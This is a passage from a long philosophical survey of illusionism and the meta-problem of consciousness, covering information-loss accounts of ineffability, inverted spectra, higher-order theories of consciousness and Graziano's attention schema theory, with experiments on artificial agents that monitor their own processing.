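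The path determines which attractor it reaches, so H(A|X) = 0. But many paths lead to the same attractor, so knowing the attractor leaves the path uncertain, and H(X|A) > 0. One can calculate the joint information in the path and the attractor in either order:

H(X) + H(A|X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

Since the second term on the left is zero, H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), which is greater than H(A). The attractor therefore always contains less information than the path. Putting the attractor into words cannot restore the lost information, so H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A). In practice the loss will be much larger, because a sentence of n characters carries at most about 8n bits, while a brain has up to about 100 billion neurons.

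For communication between two people, Ji and colleagues use a different measure, Kolmogorov complexity. K(s|m) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces s when given m. They have a good reason for the change. If Bob happens to think of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis, his thoughts are a perfect statistical guide to hers, so the Shannon measure finds no loss, even though he has misunderstood her completely. They then prove that the average ineffability of a speaker's experience, for a listener who has heard the message, is at most

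H(S|M) + K(p|q) + c

where p and q describe how the speaker's and the listener's brains behave, K(p|q) measures how much one would have to add to q to obtain p, and c is a constant. The less alike two brains are, the higher this limit. Ji and colleagues apply the result to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. She can memorise how a brain responds to red, but this does not make her own brain respond in that way, and they think that what she gains on leaving the room is closest to a new ability. The theorem gives this only limited support. It puts an upper limit on how much a very different listener will miss, and does not show that such a listener must miss anything.

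People also use "ineffability" for two different things that are easy to confuse. Somebody who reports having seen a fat cat leaves out its colour, its pose and the room it was in, but could go on to describe all of these, and nobody finds this mysterious. An evenly red wall has hardly any detail to leave out, yet it is a standard example of the indescribable. The model explains well why a scene contains more than anybody can say. Drescher's symbols better explain the wall, because the speaker has almost nothing to report about it. Ji and colleagues might answer that even red is rich, since people find it warm and aggressive and associate it with many other things. But people can list those associations, and the list does not seem to include the look of red.

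A system can also lose information without registering the loss, so if people are to *judge* that their experience goes beyond their words, their brains have to keep some record of what is lost. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor could encode how wide a range of paths leads to it, which would indicate how much detail had gone missing. They use this to interpret an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling (1960), in which people briefly saw a grid of characters. They could report any row that Sperling asked for, about four characters, but not the other rows as well, and they said they had seen more than they could report. In the model, working memory held the requested row, a summary of the grid and an estimate of how much the summary left out. People could therefore report correctly that there had been more, without knowing what it was.

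*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) adds a social motive. The optic nerve carries tens of megabits per second, while conscious report carries at most a few hundred bits per second. People want others to understand their experiences, so they keep attending to whatever their words have left out, and the paper attributes the hard problem to the discomfort this causes. On this account, losing information causes puzzlement only in those who mind the loss, which could be tested by checking whether people who care less about being understood find consciousness less puzzling.

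### A program that cannot name its colours

Muehlhauser (2017), in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, describes a small Python program by Buck Shlegeris that implements several of these ideas. A user can show the program a colour, as a number from 0 to 255, or ask it a question. The program stores the numbers in memory in the order they arrive. It answers questions using a theorem prover, software that works out what follows from a set of axioms. The theorem prover receives only the size of the difference between each pair of colours. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 and 0 are neighbours, and the difference between two colours is the shorter distance around the wheel.

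Suppose that a user shows the program the colours 20, 21 and 200. The first two differ by 1. Going up from 21 to 200 takes 179 steps, but the other way round takes only 77, so the difference is 77. Between 20 and 200 it is 76. Now replace every number x by 255 − x, which turns the wheel into its mirror image. For any two colours x and y,

|(255 − x) − (255 − y)| = |x − y|

so all the differences stay the same. Adding 30 to each number leaves them unchanged as well.

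| Version | 1st colour | 2nd colour | 3rd colour | 1st to 2nd | 2nd to 3rd | 1st to 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 20 | 21 | 200 | 1 | 77 | 76 |
| Mirrored (255 − x) | 235 | 234 | 55 | 1 | 77 | 76 |
| Shifted (x + 30) | 50 | 51 | 230 | 1 | 77 | 76 |

The theorem prover has access only to the last three columns, from which it can deduce that the first colour is more like the second than the third. But if the user asks whether the first colour is 20, the answer is yes in the stored version and no in the mirrored version. Both versions fit everything the theorem prover has received, so it concludes that the statement and its negation are both possible, which Muehlhauser translates as "I don't know". The same happens with any other value, because no whole number equals its own mirror image. The program's memory contains the number 20, though, and anyone who opens the memory can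 read it.

The program also concludes that each colour has some absolute value, even though it cannot derive which one. This seems similar to the human conviction that red has a particular look beyond its similarity to other colours. The lost information explains why the program cannot derive the value, but the program concludes that there is a value only because of the axioms Shlegeris gave it. If people have such a belief, a deflationist must still explain where they got it.

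Muehlhauser did not think the program was a compelling answer to critics who find illusionism too vague, and he did not consider it close to having moral status. He had hoped that increasingly elaborate programs would eventually reproduce so many features of human consciousness that people would begin to doubt whether anything was missing. After the project, he expected this to take more work than he had thought. Much of the code only operated the theorem prover. He had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about how good the proposal was in about a fifth of cases, and he lowered this estimate. He thought even a program with ten mechanisms would need an explanation so long that very few people would read it. He and Shlegeris did not plan to continue.

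Shlegeris found that his system of logic could not express some of the most relevant ideas, including Armstrong's explanation of why experience seems non-physical and the idea that people can hold a belief by default and later be argued out of it. For example, he thought most people casually assume that everyone sees colours as they do, until somebody describes the inverted spectrum and they realise that nothing they believe rules it out.

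### Is an inverted spectrum possible?

Philosophers call it an inverted spectrum when two people use colour words alike but see the colours swapped. In a sample run published with the code, Shlegeris asks the program whether two agents, Bob and Jane, have the same qualia for every colour. The program answers that they might or might not. If Bob has stored three colours as 20, 21 and 200, and Jane has stored them as 235, 234 and 55, as in the table, they will agree about every comparison between colours. The program assumes that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does, which is consistent with both an exact match and an inversion.

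"Possible" here means only that the program's axioms do not rule the inversion out. A physicalist can accept such an inversion, since the contents of Bob's and Jane's memories would differ physically. In *A Role for Qualia*, Rapaport (2022) compares qualia with numbers. Mathematicians can build the number 3 out of sets in more than one way, and each resulting set plays the role of 3 equally well. Similarly, different physical states could play the role of red in different agents. Bob and Jane would then have the same quale if we identify qualia by their roles, but different ones if we identify them by the states that play those roles.

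Human colours are less symmetrical than the program's wheel, so an inversion is harder to hide. The most vivid yellow is very light, while the most vivid blue is rather dark. Suppose Jane's yellow and blue have changed places, so that lemons look blue to her. No blue is both as light and as vivid as a lemon, so lemons would have to look pale or dark to her, and she would compare them with other things differently from everyone else. The philosopher C. L. Hardin used such irregularities in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) to argue against undetectable inversions.

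The program's three colours illustrate the principle. On the full wheel, every value has the same relations to its surroundings, so a mirror-image reversal would go unnoticed. But if 20, 21 and 200 were the only colours, their differences of 1, 76 and 77 would distinguish them. The colour 20 would be the one at distances 1 and 76 from the others, and swapping any of the colours would change someone's similarity judgments. A colour's relations to other colours are enough to identify it if the space is sufficiently irregular, as Clark and Rosenthal need it to be.

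A believer in inverted spectra can reply that Jane's qualities need not come from the same range as Bob's. Her whole colour space could be as lopsided as his but contain qualities he has never had, just as 235, 234 and 55 have the same gaps between them as 20, 21 and 200. No comparison between colours would reveal this. Rosenthal's theory rules it out only by holding that a quality's place in the colour space determines which quality it is, which the believer in inverted spectra denies.

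The irregularities are less of a problem for explaining why inversion *seems* possible. People who first hear of the inverted spectrum have rarely thought about whether light blues can be as vivid as light yellows, so they may reason as if colour space were symmetrical. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, lists inversion among the intuitions a theory has to explain. He thinks the central intuitions extend well beyond philosophy, but that experiments are needed to find out how far.

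### States that are indescribable but not felt

The sample run contains no question about whether seeing a colour feels like anything. The program could be unable to state the value of its colours and still never produce the judgment that it has experiences. A toy program by Brian Tomasik, described on the website Reducing Suffering, does produce that judgment. It registers a wavelength of 662, reports that it sees red, answers yes to its own question about whether seeing red feels like something, and adds that this "seems completely unexplained". It is easy to make a program print that answer, but an explanation of consciousness needs a mechanism that would lead a system to the answer for the same reasons that lead people to it. The loss of information about colours does not provide such a mechanism by itself.

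People have many states, such as beliefs, whose workings are hidden from them but do not puzzle them. Chalmers points out that somebody who believes that Canberra is in Australia does not know how the brain stores this belief, yet usually does not find that it has an indescribable feel. He adds that people who do not know how their computer carries out a task do not suppose that it must be doing something non-physical. So if hidden workings help to make colours seem special, something else must explain why beliefs do not seem special in the same way.

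A realist can also explain the ineffability of colours. Shabasson reports that some realists think people know their experiences by acquaintance, which is a direct relation to the experience rather than knowledge of facts about it. Such knowledge presumably could not be put into words, which would explain why one cannot tell a person who has never seen red what it is like. The information-loss account has the advantage of using only processes that brains are known to perform, but a realist can accept it too. Ji and colleagues include conscious experience in their model as a variable that depends on brain activity, and leave open how it does so.

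Chalmers finds another idea more promising, which he credits to the philosopher Derk Pereboom among others. A visual system needs to keep track of which objects are alike in colour. It could store every similarity separately, but 256 colours would require a list of 32,640 pairs. Giving each object one of 256 labels and comparing the labels takes much less storage. The system has no information about the physics of surfaces, so the labels represent colours as basic qualities of objects, unrelated to anything else about them. The scheme works even if objects have no such qualities. Introspection might use the same method to keep track of the brain's own states, and would then represent experiences as having simple qualities, whether or not they do. Unlike a loss of information alone, this would explain why people think there is something about red that they cannot describe. The explanation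 requires the brain to represent its own sensory states as well as the objects they are about.

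## Perceiving or thinking about one's own mental states

The most detailed accounts of how a mind could represent its own sensory states come from philosophers who were asking why some mental states are conscious and others are not. According to *higher-order theories*, a state is conscious when the person is aware of having it, and this awareness consists in a second, higher-order state that represents the first. These theories describe the second step of the chain, in which the brain represents a sensory state. Most of their supporters are realists about phenomenal consciousness.

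### The distracted driver

People who drive long distances on monotonous roads sometimes "come to" and realise that they have driven for miles without being conscious of it. They must have seen where they were going, because they stayed on the road and may even have changed gear or braked. Armstrong described this experience in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), and later used a long-distance truck driver as his example. He thought the driver perceived the road but did not perceive their own perceiving. On his account, perception is a way of acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings, and introspection, or "inner sense", is a similar way of acquiring beliefs about one's own mind. He suggested that people need inner sense for tasks such as long mental calculations, where they have to know which stage they have reached to know what to do next.

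Stoljar, in *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness*, objects that the driver also lacks something simpler, which is attention to the road. Many people think attention is part of what turns mere awareness into consciousness. If they are right, the example gives us no reason to believe in an inner sense. The driver might also have been conscious of the road all along and instantly forgotten it.

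Cases of brain damage provide better evidence that people can perceive without being conscious of it. People with blindsight have lost part of their primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. But when asked to guess, they are remarkably good at telling whether an X or an O is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can also grasp objects there with about 80% of normal accuracy or more. D.F., a patient with damage elsewhere in the visual system, does no better than chance at saying which way a slot is turned, yet she can post a letter through it almost normally.

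Blindsight does not establish what unconscious perceptions lack, because *first-order theories* can explain it without supposing that the mind monitors its own states. According to these theories, a perception is conscious if it is available for belief and reasoning, and unconscious if it only guides movement.

### Four versions of the monitor

Higher-order theorists disagree about what kind of representation the monitor produces.

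| Author | What goes in | What comes out | What becomes conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | A perception or other mental state | A perception-like awareness of that state | The state perceived |
| Lycan | The output of a sense, such as vision | A fine-grained, perception-like representation of that output | The sensory state scanned |
| Rosenthal | A sensation, thought or emotion | A thought such as "I am seeing red" | The state the thought is about |
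| Carruthers | A perception available to the system for thinking about minds | A second content, "seems red", in the same perception | The perception itself |

William Lycan held that internal monitors scan the outputs of the senses much as the senses scan the world. He argued that people can be aware of more features of their experience than they have concepts for, so the monitors must produce something more like perceptions than thoughts. Peter Carruthers objected that such a scanner would have to detect physical events in the brain and identify the experience from them. This would make it almost as complex as the visual system, and nobody has given a convincing account of why it would have evolved. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon added that an inner sense ought to malfunction occasionally. Someone might then judge that a rose is red while also judging that it seems orange to them, but this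 apparently never happens. Lycan gave up the theory in 2014. He had come to think that attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and he saw little reason to believe that attention represents the state.

Rosenthal replaced the inner sense with thought. In his view, a state of seeing red is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are seeing red. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) argue in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* that an inner sense would need its own organ and sensory qualities, and that there is no good evidence of either. They also think that concepts can capture more shades than Lycan supposed, because people can think of one shade as lighter or darker than another.

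The higher-order thought has to seem direct to the person who has it. If someone you trust tells you that you are jealous, you become aware of your jealousy, but this may not make the jealousy conscious. The higher-order thought is itself usually unconscious. To be conscious, it would have to be the object of a third-order thought, which Rosenthal thinks occurs only when people deliberately attend to their own minds. Because higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, there is no infinite regress, and people's failure to notice these thoughts is not evidence that they don't exist.

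A more practical worry is the number of thoughts required. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of many trees, cars and roofs at once, and it is hard to believe that they have a thought about each. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people take in groups of similar things at a glance and overestimate how much detail they see away from the centre of their vision.

Carruthers avoided the problem by requiring only that a perception be *available* to the system we use for thinking about minds. He also held that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems do with it. Some blind people, for example, use a device that turns a camera's pictures into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they feel only a tickle, but after controlling the camera themselves for a time, they begin to perceive objects in front of them, although the device stimulates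 them as before. Carruthers thought that a perception of green similarly acquires a second content once a system that understands experience can use it, so that it represents both green and an experience of green. Since the second content depends on the first, the two cannot conflict as Sturgeon described.

Weisberg and Rosenthal object that being disposed to be aware of something does not make anyone aware of it, just as being disposed to see something is not seeing it. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories for a first-order one, so he and Lycan both now think a state can be conscious without a higher-order state representing it.

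### Explaining experience or explaining how it seems

According to the blog post *phenomenally hot*, the philosopher Ned Block separates modest higher-order theories from ambitious ones. A modest theory explains only what it is for people to be aware of their own states, and leaves open whether states they are unaware of also feel like something. An ambitious theory is also meant to explain phenomenal consciousness.

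Weisberg and Rosenthal say their theory explains consciousness "without remainder". In their account, Rosenthal's theory of quality spaces explains sensory qualities, which can occur unconsciously, and higher-order thoughts explain how a person becomes aware of them. They argue that this covers everything "what it is like" refers to, because there can be nothing it is like *for* somebody to be in a state they are wholly unaware of.

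Frankish thinks that some higher-order theories could be reformulated as illusionist ones. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with a critic, his illusionism appears as a result of his pessimism about whether physicalist theories, including higher-order ones, can explain phenomenal consciousness. Rosenthal's theory shows why one might share this pessimism. Suppose a person's visual system unconsciously registers a red tomato, and the person then thinks "I am seeing red". The thought can explain why they say and believe that they are experiencing red. It is much less clear how the thought could give the visual state a felt quality it lacked before. And if the state had the quality all along, the thought does not explain the quality.

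Rosenthal has answered that new concepts can change how an experience feels. A course in wine tasting makes wines taste different, and one in classical music can help a listener hear the difference between oboes and clarinets. He argues that if learning to think about one's experiences in new ways changes how they feel, then thoughts about experiences may be what makes them feel like anything at all. But "oaky" describes the wine and "oboe" describes a sound, so these examples may show only that concepts of things in the world affect perception.

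A better reply from Weisberg and Rosenthal is that a sensory quality is a real property of the visual state, whether or not anyone is aware of it. This makes them realists about the quality. But they explain it entirely by what it enables a person to discriminate, and an illusionist can accept such a property without calling it phenomenal. They also expect higher-order states to compress, distort or omit features of sensory states, which is almost exactly the third step of the chain. The remaining dispute is whether to call the properties that people are aware of in this distorted way "phenomenal", the question Frankish put to weak illusionists.

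### The rock and the liver

In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked why being aware of a mental state should make it conscious, when seeing or thinking about other things, such as a rock, does not make them conscious. If the difference is that a rock is not a mental state, then perhaps being a mental state, rather than awareness, explains consciousness.

Lycan replied that a rock is the wrong sort of thing to be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that the higher-order thought is always about oneself. I can think that I am seeing red, but it is unclear what it would be to think that I am in a rock state. The objector can then use the liver as an example instead. A person who knows some physiology might correctly think "I am metabolising bilirubin", which is a thought about their own state, yet that state does not become conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that liver states, unlike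 mental states, cannot trigger such thoughts spontaneously. People learn about them only through observation or inference.

This tells us which states can become conscious, but Goldman also asked what happens to them when they do. If awareness is supposed to give a state a new felt quality, it is still unclear why a spontaneous thought about the state would do this when an inferred one does not. Rosenthal can avoid this problem by denying that the state acquires any new quality. On this reading, a state becomes conscious much as a person becomes famous when enough people know about them, without needing to change in any other way. The objection about the rock is then much weaker. But anyone who thought consciousness was a quality in the state will feel that the theory has left it out.

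### Wrong and missing targets

Any representation can be wrong, so a higher-order thought can presumably be wrong too. Suppose three people each have the thought "I am seeing red". One is in a visual state of red, another is in a visual state of green, and the third is in no relevant visual state. Rosenthal holds that all three have the same experience, because what it is like for a person depends on how that person is aware of their own mind.

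The philosopher Karen Neander (1998) was among those who thought this undermined the theory. The theory was supposed to explain experience by a relation between two states, but the higher-order state now seems to do all the work by itself. Block (2011) argued that the case of the missing target makes the theory incoherent:

1. According to the theory, a suitable higher-order thought is sufficient for a conscious experience.
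2. A state is conscious only if a higher-order thought represents it.
3. In the third person, the only relevant state is the higher-order thought itself, and no further thought represents it.
4. So this person has a conscious experience, by the first claim, but no conscious state, by the second.

Rocco Gennaro, a philosopher who defends another higher-order theory, responds by giving up the first claim. In his view, a conscious state has two parts, a first-order state and a thought about it, and there is no experience if either is missing. This avoids the contradiction, but Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what would prevent the thought from occurring by itself and, if it did, why the person would not be aware of themselves as seeing red.

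Their own solution is that the conscious state need not exist. They compare the third person to Macbeth, who is aware of a dagger in the sense that there seems to him to be one. In the same sense, a person can be aware of a visual state they are not in. Weisberg (2011) readily accepted Block's charge of abusing the notion of what-it's-like-ness, and argued that the theory captures the sense of the phrase that matters.

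Rosenthal thinks such cases really occur. Some dental patients report pain under the drill even though the relevant nerves are dead. Fear, noise and vibration apparently lead them to mistake what they feel for pain, and once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Critics can reply that the patients might be vividly imagining pain, or that their expectation of pain might produce a real first-order pain without any signal from the tooth. Block also doubts that merely thinking one is in pain could be awful in the way that pain is.

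The philosopher Richard Brown concludes instead that the higher-order state itself is phenomenally conscious, whether or not its target exists. He can then say that the third person has a conscious state that really exists. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Brown's view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain.

The reply about Macbeth makes the theory consistent, but it brings Rosenthal very close to strong illusionism. Macbeth's dagger does not exist, and a visual state that nobody is in has no properties. If someone can have the full experience of red while none of their states has any quality of redness, then to explain that experience we need only explain how such a quality is represented. Rosenthal still holds that the quality is usually there, whereas strong illusionists think that in the phenomenal sense it never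 is.

### Animals and infants

If conscious experience requires thoughts about one's own mental states, many animals may not have conscious experiences. Scientists disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about their experiences as experiences, and it seems much less likely that lizards or newborn babies can. Yet most people are confident that dogs feel pain. If they are right, that counts against Rosenthal's theory.

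Gennaro has tried to show that the thoughts could be simple. An animal might lack the concept of an experience but still be able to think "this is different from that", where "this" is an experience of red and "that" is an experience of green. But it is hard to say why the thought would be about the experiences and not about the red and green things. Gennaro has also suggested that animals might use a simple concept of seeing. But tracking where another animal's eyes are pointing may be enough to track what it can see, and this does not require thinking about its mind.

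When another animal has watched a scrub jay hide food, the jay will later return alone and move it. Rhesus monkeys competing for food seem to take account of what others can see and hear. Gennaro regards such findings as evidence that these animals can think about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he and Carruthers revised in January 2026, also notes that it may almost always be possible to explain such behaviour without higher-order states.

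When Carruthers still held his theory, he questioned the intuition instead. People who wonder what a bat feels form an image of its experience, and because the image is conscious, they may assume that the bat's experience is conscious too. This could explain why people would attribute consciousness to bats even if bats had none, but it does not show that bats have none. A defender of inner sense may be able to account for animal consciousness more easily than Rosenthal can, since a monitor that produces perceptions would not need concepts.

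### Equal performance, different awareness

Higher-order theorists expect that awareness can vary while performance stays the same, because performance depends mainly on first-order states. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham tested this in 2006. They briefly showed healthy volunteers a square or a diamond, followed by a second figure that partly masked it. The volunteers said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or only guessed. They identified the shape equally well at two different delays between shape and mask, but at the longer delay they more often said they had seen it. Lau and Passingham called this effect "relative blindsight". Brain scans showed that the difference in reported awareness was accompanied by greater activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

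Matching performance was an important improvement because people usually perform better on things they say they have seen, so an experimenter might mistake the effects of better performance for those of awareness. But Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the volunteers had judged different features of the display at the two delays. They reproduced the original difference, but found that it disappeared when people judged the same feature at both delays. The scans have a similar weakness, because the prefrontal activity might reflect attention or preparing a report.

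Interfering with the brain is a more direct test than scanning it. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues disrupted the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses and found that people became worse at judging how well they had seen something, although they performed the visual task as well as before. Daniel Bor and colleagues did not find this effect in a similar experiment in 2017. Large injuries to the prefrontal cortex, including lobotomies, do not abolish conscious experience, while damage to particular visual areas causes blindness or an inability to see motion. However, parts of the prefrontal cortex are still linked to conscious vision in most experiments that do not ask people to report what they see. These findings do not settle whether higher-order or first-order theories are correct, because some higher-order theorists, such as Gennaro, think that higher-order states may occur outside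 the prefrontal cortex.

Weisberg and Rosenthal also appeal to change blindness. John Grimes altered pictures while viewers' eyes were moving and found that the viewers missed large changes. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, including Rosenthal, that replicated and extended this work. Other experiments suggest that the visual system can register a change that the viewer has not noticed. Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that such viewers are aware of themselves as seeing the old feature while their visual system already represents the new one, which would be a case of higher-order misrepresentation.

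They doubt that any other theory can explain this. But a first-order theorist could say that the new information has reached the visual system, though it is not yet available for reasoning and report. Or the viewer may have failed to compare the two pictures. To show misrepresentation, an experiment would have to establish how the feature looked to the viewer when the visual system registered the new version.

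### Removing the monitor from an artificial agent

Experimenters can easily remove a software agent's capacity for self-monitoring and leave everything else intact, which they can't do cleanly with a person. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small artificial agents that move around a grid. An agent sees one of two cues, partly hidden by noise, and has to go to the matching zone. On half of the trials, it also states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the choice was right and loses one if it was wrong.

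The agent stores information in a shared four-slot memory, the workspace. A separate network, the self-model, receives a summary of the workspace, the agent's other internal activity and its intended action. It compresses these 89 numbers into effectively about two independent dimensions. The choice of zone depends on the workspace, while the confidence figure depends only on the self-model. Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each with its self-model intact and with the self-model's output set to zero.

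The agents chose correctly on 88.5% of trials with the self-model and 88.2% without it. Phua measured the quality of their confidence by calculating the probability that an agent was more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.92 with the self-model and exactly 0.50 without it. Phua compares the result to blindsight, since agents without the self-model could still do the task but had no indication of whether they were right.

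Much of this result follows from the wiring. The confidence output received information only from the self-model, so removing the self-model left it almost constant at around 0.54 and unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Removing the self-model could not make the agent's choices worse, because the agent did not use it to choose. Phua also trained the confidence output directly to predict whether the agent's choice would be correct. The experiment therefore shows that designers can separate acting from monitoring, but not that a system that learned to do both would separate them by itself, or that human brains do.

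Two further tests are more informative. When Phua removed the workspace but kept the self-model, the quality of the agents' confidence fell to 0.49, so the self-model was useless without a workspace to monitor. In the other test, Phua added noise to the workspace. Agents built without a self-model fell to 75% accuracy when the noise was only about 4% as strong as the signal, while agents built with one stayed above 80% with noise at 50%. The agents built with a self-model remained robust even when Phua switched it off and let their actions depend directly on the workspace, so their advantage must come at least partly from some other feature of their design or training.

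Phua says that none of the agents are conscious, with or without a self-model. If that is right, being able to track one's own accuracy is not sufficient for consciousness. This does not refute Rosenthal's theory, because the self-model was trained to estimate whether a choice would be correct, which did not require it to represent the agent as seeing anything. The self-model is closer to the higher-order system in a theory of Lau's, which marks first-order states as real perceptions or mere noise. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that such a mark is enough to make anyone aware of the state.

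Confidence measurements show what information a system has about its own processing and how well it uses that information. Even in a better experiment, they would not settle whether the system feels anything. First-order theorists, higher-order theorists and illusionists can all accept that a person who lost the information about their own processing could not tell when they were right. They would still disagree about whether the person had lost an experience or only the ability to judge and report on one.

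## Consciousness as the brain's simplified model of attention

Carruthers objected to the idea of an inner sense partly because nobody had convincingly explained why it would have evolved. In 2011 Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist who had spent years studying how the brain keeps track of the arms, proposed a theory that gives such a monitor a function. According to his attention schema theory, the brain has to control its own attention and keeps a simplified model of attention to help. When people say they are aware of something, they are describing what this model contains.

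### From attention to talk of awareness

The brain receives more information than it can process thoroughly, so signals compete. The signals that win become stronger and have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Graziano calls this competition attention. A sudden flash can win the competition automatically, but people can also direct their attention, such as to one voice at a noisy party. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, argue that the brain directs attention better if it has a model of what attention is doing. They borrow this principle from control engineering, where a controller works better with a model of the thing it controls.

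Graziano (2020) explains the idea in *Consciousness and the attention schema* by comparing attention with an arm. The brain maintains a model of the arm, the arm schema, which includes the arm's shape, its joints and how it is likely to respond to a command. The schema omits the proteins that make muscles contract and the points where muscles attach to bone, because the brain can move the arm without this information. Some of the schema's contents reach the systems for thought, and some of those reach speech, so people can close their eyes and still say where their arm is. The schema can also be wrong. It may persist after an amputation, and the person then feels a phantom limb.

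People cannot describe everything in their bodies in this way. Blood flows through the brain in a complex, constantly changing pattern, but the brain apparently has no model of it, so people know about it only from science. On Graziano's view, people can report their attention by introspection only because the brain models it. When someone attends to a hamburger, the steps are as follows:

1. Visual signals from the burger win the competition and become stronger.
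2. One model in the brain describes the burger's shape and colour. Another, the attention schema, describes what attention is doing, such as how focused it is, whether a distraction is drawing some of it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and action.
3. The attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals. What remains is a description of something immaterial that takes hold of the burger and enables the person to understand it and react to it. Graziano calls this a "magical mental possession" of things.
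4. Thought and speech draw on these models, and the person says, "I am aware of the burger." The visual model provides the information about the burger, a model of the self provides the "I", and the attention schema provides the "am aware of".

Graziano agrees that the attention schema is a higher-order representation, since it represents how the brain is handling information. But the schema is about the process that selected a visual state, whereas Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are about the state itself. The schema is also more like a perception than a thought, because the brain builds it automatically and people cannot choose not to have one.

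### How attention differs from awareness

In this theory, attention is something that happens to signals in the brain, and awareness is the brain's description of it. The two usually occur together, which is why people absorbed in one task can overlook something else in plain view. But *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016) describes an experiment in which a stimulus drew a similar amount of attention whether or not people were aware of it. Graziano thinks we should expect attention without awareness, because a model can fail to match what it represents, as the arm schema does when someone feels a phantom limb.

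Gennaro and Rosenthal object that we are aware of many things at the edge of our vision without attending to them. Graziano replies that attention need not be where the eyes are pointing. It can spread across the visual field, and things at the edge tend to drop out of awareness if they receive no attention.

Graziano identifies awareness with the attention schema mainly because awareness has the features one would expect such a schema to have. It closely tracks attention, people can think and talk about it, and they describe it as something like attention without the physical details. This is suggestive, but awareness could track attention without being a model of it. Attention might simply cause awareness, for example by admitting information to the global workspace. To support Graziano's theory in particular, one would have to show that awareness helps control attention as a model would,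 so that people control their attention less well without awareness.

### A caricature of something real

Graziano thinks that people who report awareness are describing something real. He calls the physical process of attention "i-consciousness" and the brain's simplified version of it "m-consciousness". He compares people who wonder what their awareness is to somebody who lives for years in a house with a picture of that house on the wall and never notices what the picture shows. In his view, they have not realised that their awareness is a picture of attention.

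Susan Blackmore, Dennett and Frankish all told Graziano that this was illusionism and that he should say so. He replied that he did not mind the label but would rather call m-consciousness a caricature. A caricature simplifies and distorts, but it depicts something real and serves a purpose. The brain's model of an arm is incomplete too, yet nobody thinks a person with two healthy arms is under an illusion about having them. Four years later, in *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) was more willing to use the word, arguing that some element of illusionism is almost certainly needed because the brain's models are never fully accurate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, also classes the theory as illusionist.

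In Frankish's terms, attention is a quasi-phenomenal property. Strong illusionists can agree with Graziano that attention is real and that modelling it is useful. He agrees with them that nothing in the brain has the semi-magical quality that people report. But a weak illusionist could accept the same facts and say that phenomenal consciousness has turned out to be attention. Choosing between these descriptions would require deciding how much of the brain's model must be accurate for it to count as a model of consciousness.

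Other critics object that consciousness is real, and that Graziano explains only why a machine would think and say that it was conscious. He answers that even if the brain has a real consciousness, people believe in it only because the brain contains information describing it. That information is bound to be simplified, so the consciousness people think they have must differ from the one they have. This is a good argument against treating introspection as infallible, but it gives no reason to think the information describes attention rather than something else. A realist could say that the brain has a simplified model of its real experiences, just as it has a simplified model of its arms.

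### Artificial agents that model their attention

The theory claims that a model of attention helps a system control its attention, that human brains contain such a model, and that people report its contents as experience. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers have tested the first by building small neural networks.

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a network to play catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball falls from the top and changes direction at an unpredictable point, and the network has to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. At every step, random noise turns about half of the pixels black, except inside a movable "spotlight" of 3 by 3 pixels. The noise makes the ball very hard to find, so the network has to keep the spotlight on it. Its attention schema is a second grid that shows where the spotlight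 is but contains no information about the ball.

On each of the ten steps, the network gained half a point if the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point if it wasn't, so a perfect score was 5. Wilterson and Graziano trained five networks on 150,000 games each, and their average score rose to about 3.5. When the researchers blanked out the schema during test games, performance fell sharply. Networks trained without a schema reached only about 0.4. In principle they could have done much better, because the clear patch in the main grid showed where the spotlight was.

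Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent a ready-made schema. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could learn one in a modified version of the game. The second grid now contained a black square that the agent could move independently of the spotlight. The agent learned to move the square in a way that carried information about its attention. A separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position 60% of the time from the main grid alone, and 81% of the time from both grids. Although the square did not copy the spotlight's movements exactly, the agent tracked the ball as well as one with a perfect copy, scoring 3.74 out of 4 compared with 3.73. An agent trained without the second grid scored −0.39.

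The agent still had help, because the square had the same size and starting position as the spotlight and could move in only three ways. The benefit also depended on the noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to find, and the agent did almost as well when Piefke and colleagues randomised the square's movements. So a model of attention is useful when a system cannot easily tell from its input where its attention is. It is unclear how often brains are in this position. Piefke and colleagues point out that attention in the brain also suppresses activity outside the spotlight, which could make a schema less necessary, but that distracting objects in natural scenes could make it more necessary.

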